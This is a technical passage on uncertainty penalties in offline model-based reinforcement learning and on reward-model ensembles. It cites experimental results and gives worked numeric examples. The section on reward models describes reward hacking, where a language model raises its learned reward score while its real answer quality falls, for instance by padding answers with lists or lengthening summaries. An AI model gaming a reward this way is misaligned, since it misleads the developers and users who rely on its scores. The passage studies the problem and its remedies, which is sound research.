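If the uncertainty is a standard deviation and the errors are normally distributed, λ = 1.96 gives the lower end of a 95% interval. A larger λ makes the rule more cautious.

Researchers have tested this rule extensively in offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn a policy (a way of choosing actions) from recorded trials alone. One approach trains a network to predict the result of each action, then trains the policy on its predictions. The policy can reach a high predicted reward by choosing actions whose results the network overestimates, and no new trials correct the mistake.

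Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward at every step. They prove that if the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's error, a policy's total penalised reward can't exceed its true total reward in expectation. The policy that maximises the penalised total then satisfies

its true reward ≥ true reward of any other policy − 2 × total penalty on that other policy.

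The factor of 2 arises because the learned model may undervalue the other policy by as much as its penalty, and the rule then subtracts the penalty as well. Suppose a cautious policy is worth 100 and has a total penalty of 5, while a bold one is worth 150 and has a penalty of 40. Subtracting twice the penalty gives 90 for the cautious policy and 70 for the bold one, so the learned policy is worth at least 90.

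The proof needs an upper bound on the model's error, which nobody has in practice. Yu and colleagues substitute the largest noise standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee and treat λ as a setting for the user to choose.

In their hardest tests, simulated robots had to learn one task from recordings of another. A two-legged robot, recorded while running, had to learn to jump as it ran. A four-legged one, recorded while running straight ahead, had to learn to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The table gives average total rewards, with an ordinary running task for comparison.

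| Penalty | Jumping | Running at an angle | Ordinary running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −981 | 19 | 6,409 |
| Predicted noise | 4,017 | 2,531 | 6,406 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 | 6,449 |
| True model error | 3,819 | – | 6,984 |

The penalty made a large difference on the two new tasks and almost none on the familiar one. On the jumping task, a penalty based on the rough error estimate from predicted noise worked about as well as one based on the true error, which researchers can calculate only with access to the simulator. But the penalty could not make up for missing knowledge. When the four-legged robot had to run at a 60-degree angle, the learned policy earned a reward of 841, less than half that of the best recorded trial.

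The penalty doesn't always help. On recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, Yu and colleagues' method scored 24, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. The unpenalised method it builds on scored 56, and imitating the recorded actions scored 112.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether such penalties are large where the model is wrong. They trained policies without a penalty, kept the five whose rewards the model overestimated most, and replayed in the true simulator the actions those policies had chosen inside the model. For the two-legged robot, the ensemble's total standard deviation had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the model's squared error. The correlation was 0.82 on recordings of other policies, which had not been trained to exploit the model. For this robot, a test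 on unfamiliar data alone would therefore have overstated how well the uncertainty tracks error when a policy exploits the model. For the hopping robot, however, the correlation was 0.79 in both tests.

The penalties detected large model errors better than they detected distance from the recorded data. The ensemble's standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for identifying the largest 10% of errors and 0.79 for the largest 10% of distances. This can be an advantage, because a policy may safely use a distant region if the model is accurate there.

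Lu and colleagues then tuned the type and weight of the penalty, the number of networks and the length of the imagined trials separately for each of 12 data sets. The average score rose from 34.2 for their version of MOPO to 65.2, but this gain reflects all the tuned settings, not just a better penalty. The best weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, though they are hard to compare directly because the penalty types differed. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied the MOPO approach to real robots.

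### When caution prevents discovery

A penalty large enough to prevent every bad surprise also prevents good ones. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) give the example of two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An ensemble's disagreement about the second machine is roughly ten times its disagreement about the first, so a program that penalises disagreement heavily never plays the second machine, even if it would pay out every time.

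Suppose the program has 100 plays. Always playing the first machine earns about 50 payouts. If the program instead tries the second machine ten times and then stays with the better one, it earns about 46 payouts when the second machine pays 10% of the time, and about 90 when it pays 90% of the time. A short trial therefore risks losing about 4 payouts for a possible gain of about 40. The possible loss would be much larger if one bad trial could wreck a robot.

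Ni and colleagues' method trains a policy on many plausible models without penalising uncertainty, so that the policy can learn from its first actions in the real environment. It still uses uncertainty to end an imagined trial when the ensemble's predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings. Ni and colleagues also tested versions with a penalty, and the average scores over 12 data sets were as follows.

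| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between data sets. On one set of recordings of the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The data sets that benefited most each needed a different penalty weight. Ni and colleagues found good settings by running policies in the true environment. They describe this as common practice, but a user who has only recordings can't do it.

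### Reward models and shared errors

Reward models create the same problem for language models. A reward model scores answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers. As its answers become less like those that people compared, the scores can keep rising while their actual quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

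Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of ensembles as a remedy in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models with different random seeds. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement, both to label the training pairs and later to measure the true quality of the answers. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

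The study compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. One test generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two, more cautious rules did not.

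When Coste and colleagues instead trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, this penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from real people. They built some ensembles from reward models that differed only in the final stage of training, and others from models that differed from the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In a summarisation test that selected the best of several answers, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original model's in 85.3% of cases when a single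 reward model made the selection, 87.3% with the first kind of ensemble and 90% with the second. The simple mean usually matched or nearly matched the more cautious rules.

Even the more varied ensembles rewarded some of the same flaws. After the language model was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training on summary preferences doubled the length of the summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed many of the numbers.

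An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. If five reward models each give a score of 3 to an answer that deserves 1, the mean and the lowest score are both 3 and the variance is zero, so no choice of λ changes the result. The members agree because they extrapolate in the same way, as in the ensemble that continued the cubic along its tangent. Coste and colleagues' larger gains are compatible with this, since random seeds and flipped labels produce errors that differ between members. Averaging the scores, taking the lowest or penalising variance can reduce those errors.

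### Newer estimates of reward uncertainty

Much of the later work reduced the compute that ensembles need or made their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network, single models made by averaging the weights of several, and models that send different prompts to different specialised parts. None of these changes guarantees that the members' errors will differ on a new kind of answer.

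*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses distance instead of ensemble disagreement. It penalises an answer whose internal features are far from those of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. This can catch a strange answer that every member of an ensemble would score highly, but it can also penalise an unusually good one, since distance alone doesn't indicate whether the score is wrong.

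*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate a calibrated uncertainty for each reward score, and reduces the influence of uncertain scores on training. On three preference data sets, its uncertainty estimates ranked reward predictions by reliability better than earlier methods did. The main experiments used fixed data, and the paper leaves broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work. Those tests matter because training changes the distribution of answers, so the conformal guarantee from the original answers no longer applies.

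Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three combination rules are special cases or approximations of one formula,

cautious score = −β log(average of exp(−score / β)).

A large β gives the mean and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is then 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

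| β | Full formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives a score far below any ensemble member's score, so it is more pessimistic than those scores justify. The full formula avoids this, but still gives 3 if every member wrongly gives 3. Hahami and colleagues present theory without experiments, and note that the formula is only as informative as the distribution of scores it uses.

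### Good decisions from inaccurate intervals

Hahami and colleagues also suggest that a freely chosen penalty weight, λ, may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty. If every standard deviation were a third of its correct size, the 95% intervals would cover only about 49% of normally distributed errors. Tripling λ would still lead to the same decisions as using the correct standard deviations. A successful penalty therefore doesn't show that the intervals have the right coverage, especially if researchers tuned its weight on true outcomes.

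In the concrete example, the engineer chooses mix A whenever the half-width for mix B is above about 9. A half-width of 10 would cover only 68% of unfamiliar mixes, yet it leads to the same choice as the correct 19.6. With a half-width of 30, the engineer would also reject B, but would reject a much stronger unfamiliar mix as well, one with a predicted and true strength of 70. With the correct half-width, the engineer would have accepted that mix.

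An engineer who can take a few measurements can find such mistakes by testing some of the selected candidates. In Yang and colleagues' wing experiments, one program ran a simulation after every eight rounds of searching and used the result to guide the next designs. At medium and high load, 77% of its simulated wings gave valid scores, and its final recommendation was valid in all ten runs at each load. The program that simulated only its 32 highest-scoring wings gave a valid recommendation in four runs at medium load and five at high load. Using the results only to reorder a fixed list of candidates didn't help, because many of the listed wings shared the same problems.
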